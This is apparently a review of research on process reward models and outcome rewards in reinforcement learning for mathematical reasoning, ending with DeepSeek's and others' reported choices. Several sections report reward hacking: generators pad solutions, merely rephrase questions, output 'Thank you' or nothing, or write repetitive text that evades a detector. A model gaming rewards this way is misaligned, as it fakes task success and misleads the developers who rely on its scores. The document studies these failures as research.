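The left side is the amount of information about the steps that the reasoning must contain. On the right, *H*(*D* | *R*) is how uncertain the outcome is before any reasoning, *H*_b(*P*ₑ) is a penalty for wrong verdicts, which is zero if the verdicts are perfect, and the last term is how uncertain the outcome would remain if the step labels were known. Suppose right and wrong outcomes are equally likely beforehand, which makes the first term 1 bit. If the verdict is wrong 10% of the time, the penalty is about 0.47 bits. If the step labels also fully determine the outcome, the last term is zero, and the reasoning must contain at least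 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the steps.

That guarantee is weak. The bound can't exceed 1 bit because an outcome has only two values, but identifying the first error in an eight-step solution, or saying that there is none, can take about 3 bits. The last term also grows on hard problems, where many flawed solutions have right answers. In ProcessBench, knowing only whether a solution contains a wrong step leaves about 0.11 bits of uncertainty about whether its answer is right on GSM8K and 0.70 bits on Omni-MATH. Yet TIPS scored 80.0 on Omni-MATH. It more likely succeeded because the base model could already check steps and the training taught it to do so consistently.

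The failures fit this reading. When Fan and colleagues trained an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it quickly got better at judging whole solutions, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. It had apparently learned to detect that a solution was wrong without locating the error. A version of the model trained on R1's reasoning kept improving on both. Gains were also smaller for agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, partly because an agent can fail by leaving something out, with no clearly wrong step to find. Accuracy in finding an agent's first error rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points on average.

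*GPRM* (2026), another generative judge, reads the later steps before it labels the current one. It checks whether the step is itself correct and whether it still helps solve the problem. When the method guides a search, it must extend each candidate step into a full solution before scoring that step.

### Step scores from inside a model

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, looked for step labels in the internal workings of mixture-of-experts models. Such a model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The router assigns each expert a probability. Deng and colleagues score a step as

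$$C = M + H - D$$

where *M* is the average probability given to the chosen experts over the whole step, *H* is the same average over its opening tokens, and *D* is how much the probability varies within the step. They used a 30-billion-parameter model to score solutions in this way and trained a separate PRM to predict the scores.

In the test, a model wrote a solution, discarded everything from the lowest-scoring step onwards, and tried again from there. This raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score on six tasks in mathematics, coding and other subjects from 61.0% to 64.3%. Using a PRM with Monte Carlo labels raised it to 62.2%.

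These results provide little evidence about finding wrong steps. Deng and colleagues rescale the three quantities within each solution, so the scores rank its steps but can't show whether any of them is wrong, as ProcessBench requires. In a separate check on wrong solutions, they identified the step from which a fresh attempt was most likely to succeed. Choosing by score found such a step 58.3% of the time, compared with 51.1% for choosing at random. The main experiments also don't include a PRM trained on human labels for comparison.

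### The value of human labels, now and in 2023

TIPS beat the PRM trained on PRM800K by almost 29 points, but this isn't a clean comparison of outcome labels with human ones, because the models also differ and only one writes out its reasoning. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating what the human labels add. They trained Qwen3-4B as a PRM on a fifth of PRM800K, on a larger set of solutions labelled by outcome, or on both.

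Their PRM keeps a running probability *p* that the reasoning so far is valid. For each step it estimates α, the chance that the step breaks valid reasoning, and β, the chance that it repairs an earlier error:

$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

If *p* was 0.9, α is 0.1 and β is 0.5, the new value is 0.81 + 0.05 = 0.86. The formula links every step to the last one, so an outcome label can influence the scores of all earlier steps. It also allows for recovery from mistakes, which PRM800K's labels rarely show because they usually stop at the first error.

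| Training labels | ProcessBench average | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| Human step labels only | 58.3 | 72.0 |
| Outcome labels only | 56.2 | 74.2 |
| Both | 65.8 | 74.4 |

Adding human labels to outcome labels raised the error-finding score by 9.6 points and best-of-N accuracy by 0.2. So in 2026 a modest number of human labels could still make an ordinary PRM better at locating errors, though hardly better at choosing answers. A reward model had already improved the outcome labels somewhat by filtering out doubtful cases. Gan and colleagues' PRM also remains far behind the generative judges, and nobody in these studies tested whether adding human labels would improve TIPS. Human judgement of steps is harder to replace in testing than in training, because every ProcessBench score in this section depends on experts who read 3,400 solutions.

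OpenAI may still have needed its labellers in 2023, because the automatic methods that later beat PRM800K required a language model that could already check mathematics. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, one of the best open models of early 2024, scored 29.1 on ProcessBench, about half the score of the PRM trained on PRM800K. In mid-2023, Lightman also had doubts about using GPT-4 as a labeller. PRM800K has been public since then, so the later judge models may have learned from it. The tests also don't directly measure OpenAI's own PRM, which is far larger than the 7-billion-parameter model used to represent PRM800K.

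## Process rewards in reinforcement learning: theory and experiments

Tests of error-finding do not train the generator, the model that writes the solutions. Since 2024, researchers have also tested step rewards for training it, mostly with GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek later used for R1.

### How GRPO divides credit

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced GRPO as a cheaper alternative to PPO, the algorithm in the Math-Shepherd experiments. PPO needs a second model, usually about as large as the generator, to predict how much reward a partial solution will lead to. GRPO drops that model and compares each solution with others to the same problem:

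1. The generator writes a group of G solutions to a problem.
2. A reward model or an answer check gives each solution a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation.
4. Every token in a solution gets the result as its credit, which is known as the advantage.
5. Training makes tokens with positive credit more likely and tokens with negative credit less likely, within limits on how far the generator may move at once.

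For solution *i* with reward *r*ᵢ, the credit is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose two of eight solutions are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so every token in a right solution gets a credit of 1.73 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight solutions are right or all eight are wrong, the rewards are identical and the generator learns nothing from the group.

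In the process version, a PRM scores every step, and the algorithm normalises the scores across all the steps in the group. A token's credit is then the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and every later one:

$$A_{i,t} = \sum_{j\,:\,e_j \ge t} \tilde r_{i,j}$$

Here *r̃*ᵢⱼ is the normalised score of step *j* in solution *i*, and *e*ⱼ is the position of that step's last token. The flawed solution to the problem about Beth's cookies has a correct first step (4 × 2 = 8), a wrong multiplication (8 × 12 = 86) and a wrong final division. If their normalised scores are 1, −1 and −1, the credits are −1, −2 and −1. The second step gets the largest penalty. The first step still gets a negative credit because the negative scores of the later steps are added to its own.

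Answer-only GRPO would penalize all three steps equally. When a solution happens to reach the right answer despite a wrong step, it also rewards that step as much as the correct ones around it. This is the credit-assignment argument for step rewards. The argument is about efficiency, because 4 × 2 = 8 will also appear in successful solutions, and its average credit over many samples should be positive. With step rewards, the model should learn the same thing from fewer samples, especially when solutions are long. Step rewards can also provide a training signal when every solution in a group fails.

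### The statistical case for outcome labels

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) studied how much a learner loses by observing only outcomes. In their main setting, a fixed policy has already produced a set of solutions. Each solution's total reward is the sum of its step rewards, but the learner receives only the total. It uses least squares to pick the candidate reward function whose predicted totals best fit the observed ones, then uses that function's predicted step rewards as if they were real labels.

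Let *J*(π) be the true expected reward of some new policy π, and *Ĵ*(π) the estimate from the fitted step rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

*H* is the number of steps, *n* is the number of solutions, |ℛ| is the number of candidate functions, and ≲ hides a constant. *C*(π) measures how well the data cover the new policy π. It is the largest ratio of how often π takes a particular step in a particular situation to how often the policy that produced the data took it. Four times as much data halves the error. If *C*(π) stays the same, doubling the number of steps multiplies the data needed for the same error by eight.

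The bound depends on coverage of single steps, whereas the obvious approach to outcome data needs coverage of whole solutions. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 steps, it is about a million (2²⁰) times as likely to produce the whole sequence. The single-step ratio can be far smaller than the whole-sequence ratio where many routes lead to the same situation, as in a board game. The proof relies on those shared situations. In one solution, an overestimate of an early step's reward can cancel an underestimate of a later one, so the total looks right. But if many different beginnings and endings meet at the same situation, the errors can't cancel in every combination.

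Jia and colleagues conclude that any advantage of step labels in practice probably comes from limitations of the algorithms, since the data contain nearly enough information. The theorem assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates, that total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the data cover the new policy. Coverage is the difficult assumption for language models. A partial solution is a string of text that can be reached in only one way, so the last situation contains the whole solution. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing a related method for training on preferences, that the single-step ratio then becomes essentially the whole-solution ratio. Standard bounds for step-labelled data contain the same ratio, so the comparison between the two kinds of supervision still holds, but neither bound then guarantees that a realistic amount of data will be enough.

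The theorem also treats a step label as a share of the total reward, whereas human labels in PRM800K record a person's judgment of the step. In the theory, a solution that reaches the right answer through a false step earns full reward, so no number of these totals would show that a person would reject the step.

The theorem does not settle the case of reinforcement learning of the kind DeepSeek used, in which the generator keeps producing new data as it learns. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same three researchers and others, addresses this setting. It gives an algorithm that learns from outcomes alone with a number of samples proportional to *H*³/ε², where ε is the permitted shortfall from the best policy, multiplied by a measure of how hard the problem is to cover. But it also constructs a two-step problem whose reward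 depends on *d* unknown quantities, where the number of samples needed grows roughly as *d*²/ε² with step rewards and exponentially in *d* with outcomes alone.

This rules out the claim that outcomes are always nearly as good, but it doesn't show that mathematics problems resemble the constructed case. Chen and colleagues also found that learning a reward model first and then exploring with it can fail no matter how much data the learner collects, because a wrong reward model can steer exploration away from the data that would correct it. Their algorithm avoids this by fitting the rewards and the policy's expected success together.

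### Rewarding progress

A step reward doesn't have to measure correctness. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that it should measure how much a step changes the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. A model called the prover, which they keep separate from the generator, supplies that chance. Let *Q*(*s*ₕ, *a*ₕ) be the prover's probability of success if it takes over after step *h*. The reward for the step is the difference from the step before:

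$$A(s_h,a_h) = Q(s_h,a_h) - Q(s_{h-1},a_{h-1})$$

Suppose the prover's chance of success starts at 0.2 and goes to 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 1 over four steps. Each step's reward is the change in that chance, so the rewards are 0.3, 0, 0.4 and 0.1. They add up to 0.8, the final outcome of 1 minus the starting chance of 0.2. The total is also 0.8 for any other correct solution to the problem and −0.2 for any wrong one, regardless of length.

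This arithmetic underlies another theorem by Jia and colleagues, that using the changes in any policy's chance of success as step rewards does not alter which policy is best. Using the chances themselves can change which policy is best. In the example they add up to 2.9, and a useless extra step after the third would add another 0.9. Jia and colleagues construct a case in which training on the chances produces a policy that falls short of the best one by at least a third of the maximum reward. Monte Carlo labels like Math-Shepherd's estimate these chances, so a generator trained on their sum may learn a suboptimal policy even if every estimate is perfect.

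A process reward can leave the best policy unchanged without speeding up learning. Setlur and colleagues point out that if the prover is the generator itself, the update is the same as with outcome rewards alone. A very weak prover fails from almost every step and a very strong one succeeds from almost every step, so neither distinguishes good steps from bad ones. They therefore recommend a moderately strong prover that broadly agrees with the generator about which steps help, such as the generator taking the best of several attempts.

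Suppose the generator succeeds 5% of the time after one step and 10% after another. With four attempts and a perfect check, the chances of at least one success are 19% and 34%, so the gap grows from 5 to 16 percentage points. But if the generator starts at 30% and 50%, at least one of 32 attempts will almost always succeed from either step, and the gap nearly disappears.

In their reinforcement learning experiments, Setlur and colleagues credited each step with the usual outcome term plus a multiple of how much the step changed the prover's chance of success. They trained versions of Google's Gemma with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters on MATH. Accuracy rose by 11% for the smaller model and 15% for the larger, in each case over 7% more than with outcome rewards alone (the abstract says over 6%). Training with step rewards also matched the accuracy of outcome rewards alone using about a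 sixth of the samples. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models, so the larger one learned from a weaker model's chances of success.

Step rewards also helped the generator keep using varied approaches. Given 64 or more attempts per problem, the smaller model trained on outcomes alone solved fewer problems than it had before reinforcement learning. The model trained with progress rewards solved more at every number of attempts tested, up to 128, and could solve some problems that the original model had failed 256 times.

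These step rewards needed no human judgement of steps. Like Math-Shepherd's, the reward model learned from continuations with known answers, but it used them to estimate a different quantity. Setlur and colleagues report that earlier automatic step rewards gained only 1% to 2% over outcome rewards, so the choice of quantity seems to matter a good deal.

### How a generator exploits step scores

Adding up raw step scores rewards extra steps, even when a PRM judges each step reasonably. Suppose a padded solution has twelve trivial steps, such as restatements of the problem, that score 0.8 each, and a real solution has four steps that score 0.9 each. The padded solution totals 9.6 and the real one totals 3.6.

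Normalising the scores as in DeepSeekMath doesn't reliably remove this incentive. If the two solutions make up the whole group, the mean step score is 0.825, so trivial steps fall below the mean and get negative scores. But if the group also contains a poor solution with four steps at 0.2, the mean falls to 0.7, which puts each trivial step 0.1 above the mean and each real step 0.2 above. Twelve trivial steps then total 1.2, while four real ones total 0.8. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change which total is larger.

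When Setlur and colleagues rewarded each step by a strong prover's chance of success after it, rather than by how much the step changed that chance, the generator learned to do nothing but rephrase the question. A strong prover can succeed after a rephrasing, so each rephrasing scored well.

Taking the minimum step score removes the incentive to pad, because no extra step can raise a solution's reward. The padded solution then gets 0.8 and the real one 0.9. The minimum also creates a weaker incentive to write very little, since each further step could lower the reward and a very short solution is safe if the PRM approves of its steps.

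### Replacing the sum with the minimum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, tested both rules with a PRM trained on PRM800K, which makes their study one of the few direct trials of human step labels in reinforcement learning. Their method, PURE, credits every step up to the worst one with the worst step's score and gives later steps nothing. For a solution with step scores *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, where step *w* has the lowest score, the credit is

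$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

In practice they used a smooth approximation that gives the lowest scores most of the weight.

One solution from their training runs had three planning steps followed by six working steps, several of which the PRM scored as wrong. With summed scores, the planning steps got credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six working steps got negative credit. An update would therefore make the generator more likely to plan and less likely to attempt the problem. Under the minimum rule, all nine steps got negative credit, and the first step the PRM scored as wrong got the most negative credit.

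Cheng and colleagues trained three models from the Qwen family on about 8,000 MATH problems. One version used only the PRM, another used only an answer check, and a third used both but had answers for only a tenth of the problems. The figures are average percentages of problems solved across five competition-level tests, with the minimum rule for both versions that used the PRM.

| Generator | Before | Answer check only | PRM only | PRM and a tenth of the answers |
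|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |

Training on the sum of the PRM's scores collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average score had fallen to around 30, below its 39.5 before training. With the minimum score, the PRM alone did about as well as the answer check and reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% as many training steps.

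One small test, AMC 2023, accounts for 4.5 points of the combination's five-point lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The combination solved 82.5% of the problems on that test, and the answer check solved 60.0%. On the other four tests, the combination's average lead is 0.6 points. Cheng and colleagues also reported each run's best saved checkpoint, which favours runs with large fluctuations. The gains on Qwen2.5-7B are spread more evenly, with leads of four to five points on four of the five tests.

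Even with the minimum rule, every run that relied on the PRM alone eventually went wrong. In the run that reached 49.3, the PRM's reward kept rising after training step 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The generator had learned to write "Thank you," "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a harmless opening could earn a high score as a complete solution.

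Cheng and colleagues describe two other forms of reward hacking. With summed scores, the generator learned to plan without solving, as in the example above. When they instead subtracted an average step score from each step, solutions with more steps lost more of their total score. The generator then learned to put everything into one very long step, which left the PRM no separate steps to judge.

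Answers for a tenth of the problems were enough to prevent the collapse into empty replies. But in a run that doubled the weight of the PRM's scores, the generator began to produce long, repetitive solutions that still ended with the right answer. These solutions passed the answer check, and the PRM didn't penalize them because PRM800K contained nothing like them. Training collapsed within five updates. Giving such solutions no reward didn't help much, because the generator then produced kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

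### Step rewards learned from outcomes

A frozen PRM becomes less reliable as the generator's solutions move away from those the PRM was trained on. Shao and colleagues tried to correct this in DeepSeekMath by retraining the reward model on the generator's new solutions, mixed with 10% of the old data. They found a marked improvement, mostly in the first round. PRIME, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), updates its PRM throughout training using only outcome labels.

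The idea comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). Instead of giving a reward model a separate output for its score, the method defines the reward of a solution *y* as the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities:

$$r(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

π_φ is the model in training and π_ref a fixed reference model. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm splits into one term per token. Training fits the total to the outcome, and the terms then serve as rewards for parts of the solution. If the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference gives it 0.3, that token's reward is log 2, or about 0.69.

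Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the outcome labels did not improve results further in those experiments. According to the 2024 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, PRIME retrains this reward model on the same batches of solutions used to train the generator and adds the outcome reward to the token rewards.

The model card for *Eurus 2 7B PRIME*, which Cui and colleagues trained this way, gives an average score of 48.9, up 16.7 points from 32.2. It lists 230,000 examples of supervised training data, 150,000 problems for reinforcement learning with four solutions each, and no separate data for the reward model. The 16.7-point gain comes from reinforcement learning as a whole, so it doesn't isolate the effect of step rewards.

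Later studies compared the released PRIME model with answer-only training from the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Cheng and colleagues list PRIME at 48.9 and their own answer-only run at 48.3. On a different set of tests, *GRPO-VPS* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports 50.1 for PRIME and 51.2 for plain GRPO. PRIME had different training data from both baselines, so these comparisons don't establish whether its step rewards help, but they show no sign of a large advantage. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that rewards like PRIME's may generalise less well than those from a separate scoring output, perhaps because they depend more on superficial features of wording.

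### Comparisons with answer-only training

DeepSeek ran one of the earliest comparisons of step and outcome rewards with GRPO. In DeepSeekMath, Shao and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model and found that step rewards beat outcome rewards on GSM8K and MATH, though they published the results only as curves. Both kinds of reward came from trained reward models, so the experiment, like Math-Shepherd's, does not show whether step rewards would beat checking the answer directly, the method DeepSeek chose for R1 a year later.

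Three studies from 2026 use that harder baseline. Wang, Zhu and colleagues get a step signal without a PRM. They divide a solution into segments and, after each one, measure the probability that the generator would give the reference answer immediately. A segment's signal is the change in that probability, which they multiply by 1.2 and add to the solution's ordinary outcome credit. This resembles Setlur and colleagues' idea of progress but needs neither a prover nor extra continuations. It also avoids the equivalence that makes a generator useless as its own prover, because the probability of stating the answer immediately differs from the chance of reaching it after more work.

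*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) adds a frozen PRM's score to the outcome credit. Wrong solutions can score highly if they read well. In one example, the problem was to maximise an expression in four variables, and the solution assumed without justification that all four were equal. Its answer was 3/4 instead of (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81, yet its PRM score was 0.736. The method leaves the scores of right solutions unchanged, but subtracts from each wrong solution's score the mean for wrong solutions in its group. In this case the mean was 0.643, so the bonus fell to 0.093.

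*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) uses the smallest model. Its reward is the share of generated steps whose calculations match those in GSM8K's human-written solutions.

| Study | Generator | Source of step signal | Test | Answer only | With step signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | 1.5B | probability of the reference answer | average of four | 41.0 | 43.6 |
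| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | 1.5B | trained PRM | average of four | 41.0 | 40.7 |
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | 7B | probability of the reference answer | average of four | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | 7B | trained PRM | average of four | 51.2 | 52.0 |
| Rezaei Ravari and colleagues | 1.5B | trained PRM | MATH-500 | 69.7 | 74.9 |
| Palandye and colleagues | 0.5B | reference calculations | GSM8K | 53.8 | 63.7 |

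The comparison by Wang, Zhu and colleagues is the best controlled, because they tested their own signal and the trained PRM in the same training pipeline on the same 7,500 MATH problems. The PRM made almost no difference. Their own signal helped a little and shortened solutions by 11% to 14%. Again, much of the gain at 1.5 billion parameters comes from AMC 2023, where accuracy rose from 46.9% to 55.0%, although accuracy on MATH also rose by 3.4 points. A version of GRPO that used Monte Carlo continuations to reward segments did worse than plain GRPO at both sizes.

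Rezaei Ravari and colleagues report a larger gain from a PRM, averaged over ten random seeds, even though their baseline had 16 solutions per problem instead of eight. But their PRM has 7 billion parameters and their generator has 1.5 billion, so the generator may have benefited from the larger model's knowledge, which was not available in answer-only training.

The subtraction may also explain part of the gain. It applies only to wrong solutions, so on average it pushes the generator away from wrong answers. The method thus strengthens the outcome reward as well as adding information about steps. The paper argues that the subtraction leaves the expected update unchanged and only reduces noise. That would be true if a constant were subtracted from every solution's score, not only from the scores of wrong solutions.

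The ten-point gain on GSM8K came with worse reasoning. The paper's table contradicts the abstract's statement that step rewards produced more valid reasoning than outcome rewards. On 45 questions, reasoning was valid in 22% of solutions after training on step rewards alone, 40% after training on outcome rewards alone and 56% with no training. The model trained on step rewards alone also produced solutions that differed most in length from the reference solutions. Evidently, a solution could match a reference calculation without a coherent argument. A mixture with 90% of the weight on step rewards lowered accuracy by 2.6 points but raised the share of solutions with valid reasoning to 60%. These percentages are rough because the sample was so small.

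### Scale and the source of the signal

The largest generator in these experiments has 9 billion parameters, and most runs lasted a few hundred training steps. The gains show no consistent trend across the model sizes tested. Wang, Zhu and colleagues measured a gain of 2.6 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 1.1 points at 7 billion, while Setlur and colleagues found an advantage over outcome rewards of more than 7% at both 2 and 9 billion. Cheng and colleagues' PRM alone scored 0.3 points below the answer check on the smaller Qwen2.5-Math model and 1.0 above it on the larger. These results are not a sound basis for predicting how step rewards would affect a model a hundred times larger.

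If process rewards mainly speed up learning, longer training could erase their benefit. A generator that learns three times as fast has a large lead early on, but answer-only training may catch up if the developer draws more samples. It nearly caught up in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, where the PRM alone and the answer check finished within two points of each other on all three models. Long runs also give a generator more time to learn to exploit flaws in a fixed PRM. Setlur and colleagues' results are the best evidence for a benefit beyond speed, because their generator learned to solve problems that extra sampling had not solved.

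Most of these step signals come from known answers. Setlur and colleagues' prover, PRIME's implicit rewards and the probabilities in *GRPO-VPS* all need a reference answer for each problem, which they use to give feedback on smaller parts of the solution. The exception is Cheng and colleagues' PRM, which learned from human judgements. Training with this PRM and 800 answers worked at least as well as training with 8,000 answers and no PRM. In school and competition mathematics, where answers are plentiful, that saving is modest compared with the effort of collecting 800,000 human labels. It would matter more for problems whose answers are scarce, if a PRM trained on mathematics could judge the steps in their solutions.

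## What DeepSeek and other developers reported

DeepSeek tried process rewards while developing R1, whose base model has 671 billion parameters, far more than the generators in most published trials. *DeepSeek-R1* reports the outcome in one paragraph under the heading "Unsuccessful Attempts". DeepSeek's claim was narrower than "PRMs don't work", which readers often take the paragraph to prove.

### DeepSeek's account

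DeepSeek calls a PRM a reasonable way to guide a model towards better approaches, then lists three limitations:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a step.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the training pipeline.

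DeepSeek acknowledges that PRMs are good at reranking a model's best answers and can help guide a search. In its own large-scale reinforcement learning experiments, however, it found that their advantages were limited compared with the added computation. It also cautions that its failures do not imply that the approach cannot produce effective reasoning models.

DeepSeek published no figures to support this judgement. It did not report training curves, the PRM's size, or accuracy with and without the PRM, and it did not say where the step labels came from. The peer-reviewed version, which *Nature* published in September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, did not add this information. The paragraph in its supplement matches the one in the January preprint except for the citation format. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek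 AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the reviewers' comments led DeepSeek to describe the model in less human terms and to add technical details, including the kinds of data it had used.

The objection about reward hacking applies to other learned reward models as well as those that score steps. In a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, the company explains that it avoided both outcome and process reward models on reasoning tasks. The hacking it documents came from a reward model that scored the helpfulness of general answers. DeepSeek still used that model, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning.

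DeepSeek also abandoned Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the game-playing program AlphaGo. It had the model divide its answers into parts, used a value model to guide a search among possible continuations, and trained both models on the results. Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position, so DeepSeek limited how far each point in the tree could branch, which could leave the search stuck on a mediocre solution. DeepSeek also found it hard to train a value model accurate enough to guide every step. As with PRMs, it concluded that the method could help a finished model find answers but had not worked as a way to improve the model repeatedly.

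### How the objections hold up

Defining a step is difficult but manageable in mathematics. OmegaPRM divided solutions without regard to meaning, and its PRM still slightly beat majority voting. Step boundaries matter more in reinforcement learning, because the generator can change them. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, the generator learned to put a whole solution into a single step.

The objection to the labels was strong in January 2025, when hard Monte Carlo labels had matched the human labels in PRM800K's test portion only about two-thirds of the time. Machine judges have since become much better at finding errors in short solutions, but advanced proofs remain harder. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested whether models could reject invalid proofs for reasons that agreed with those of experts. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did so for 55.8% of the invalid proofs. Two others accepted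 more than 95% of the valid proofs but met that standard for only 32.0% and 30.7% of the invalid ones. Stronger models have come out since the July 2026 test, so these figures may understate what machine judges can now do.

Long reasoning creates a further problem for step labels, because a reasoning model often makes a mistake and then goes back to correct it. DeepSeek raises this in the *Nature* supplement when it explains why it dropped PPO's value model, which has to predict the final reward from a partial solution. As the reasoning gets longer, the reasoning model is more likely to revise what it has written, so the final reward is harder to predict from a partial solution. Monte Carlo labels estimate nearly the same quantity, so they should have the same problem.

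The evidence mostly supports DeepSeek's claim that using a PRM "inevitably" leads to reward hacking, though "inevitably" is too strong. When Cheng and colleagues used a PRM as the only source of reward, training eventually failed, but including a small share of checkable answers kept the generator from collapsing into empty replies.

The computation needed to retrain a PRM depends heavily on the labelling method. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a sister model to R1, by reinforcement learning alone. The run had 10,400 steps with 512 solutions each, or about 5.3 million solutions. If each solution had 100 steps and DeepSeek wanted Monte Carlo labels for 1% of the solutions to keep a PRM up to date, eight continuations per step would add up to about 43 million continuations, eight times the number of solutions in the whole run. Binary search for the first error would need only about seven checks per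 solution, reducing the total to about 3 million continuations. That is still a large addition to the run, whereas comparing an answer with a reference takes almost no computation.

Reranking, which DeepSeek conceded PRMs can do well, could help R1 less than it had helped GPT-4. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), R1 averaged 79.8% with one attempt per problem. A majority vote among 64 attempts solved 26 problems (86.7%), and at least one of the 64 was right on 27 (90.0%). A perfect reward model choosing among those attempts would therefore have beaten the vote by one problem, or 3.3 percentage points. In OpenAI's 2023 experiment, the PRM beat majority voting by 8.6 points.

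### What a failed attempt can establish

R1-Zero is stronger evidence than the paragraph on PRMs because its results don't depend on how well DeepSeek carried out its PRM experiments. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, with rewards only for correct answers and the required format. This shows that a developer with a strong base model can get large gains in competition mathematics without step labels.

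The failure itself is harder to interpret, because a method can fail for reasons that have little to do with its merits. One of two examples in the supplement is DeepSeek's comparison of PPO with GRPO on MATH, using a model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse when λ, which controls how much the algorithm relies on its value model's predictions, was set to its usual value of 0.95. PPO nearly caught up when DeepSeek raised λ to 1, so a test at the default alone would have made PPO look like a failure.

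The other example is answer-only reinforcement learning, the method that made R1 successful. DeepSeek first tried it on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves. The gains appeared only when DeepSeek moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more. Had it given up earlier, the method might have been on its list of unsuccessful attempts. Size doesn't fully explain the early failures, however, because the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-Math-7B later reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 training steps, compared with 7.9% for the standard version tuned to follow instructions.

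Nobody outside DeepSeek can tell whether its PRM had a similar problem. The company may have tested one weak PRM for a week or several good ones for months. Its report is good evidence that a capable team that could choose its methods found checking answers a better use of its computing budget in 2024 than using a PRM. It is much weaker evidence about what a better PRM could do, or about problems that have no answer to check.

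Inexperience is an unlikely explanation, because six of the nine people who wrote Math-Shepherd also contributed to R1. Peiyi Wang, Zhihong Shao, Runxin Xu and Yu Wu were core contributors, and Damai Dai and Deli Chen were on the longer list of contributors. Wang had done the Math-Shepherd work during an internship at DeepSeek. The four core contributors named here also wrote DeepSeekMath. In both papers, they found that step rewards beat a learned ORM's rewards in small models, but they did not compare step rewards with a direct check of the answer.

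### Kimi and Qwen

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, made the same choice for Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model announced in the same month as R1. It described its reinforcement learning method as simple and effective, with no tree search, value function or PRM. Moonshot's explanation concerned value functions, but it also applies to many PRMs. A solution in which the model makes a mistake and then corrects it is a useful example for a model learning by trial and error. Penalising the mistake discourages such solutions, while rewarding a correct final answer reinforces the whole solution, including the correction.

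This is a good argument against penalising every false start, but it doesn't rule out step labels. OpenAI's instructions for PRM800K allowed a positive rating for a sensible idea that later failed. Answer-only training has the opposite fault, since it rewards pointless detours as much as useful ones whenever the answer is right. Moonshot's choice adds some weight to DeepSeek's because a second team got excellent results without a PRM, but it isn't a second failed trial of PRMs.

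Alibaba's Qwen team released its own PRMs in January 2025 and evaluated them on best-of-N selection and error-finding, the uses that DeepSeek had also endorsed. A few months later, the team released the Qwen3 family of models and described training with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems paired with verifiers, which check the result.

### DeepSeek's return to judging the reasoning

In November 2025, DeepSeek went back to rewarding the quality of reasoning, this time for mathematical proofs, where checking the final answer often doesn't help. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers often approved proofs with obvious flaws.

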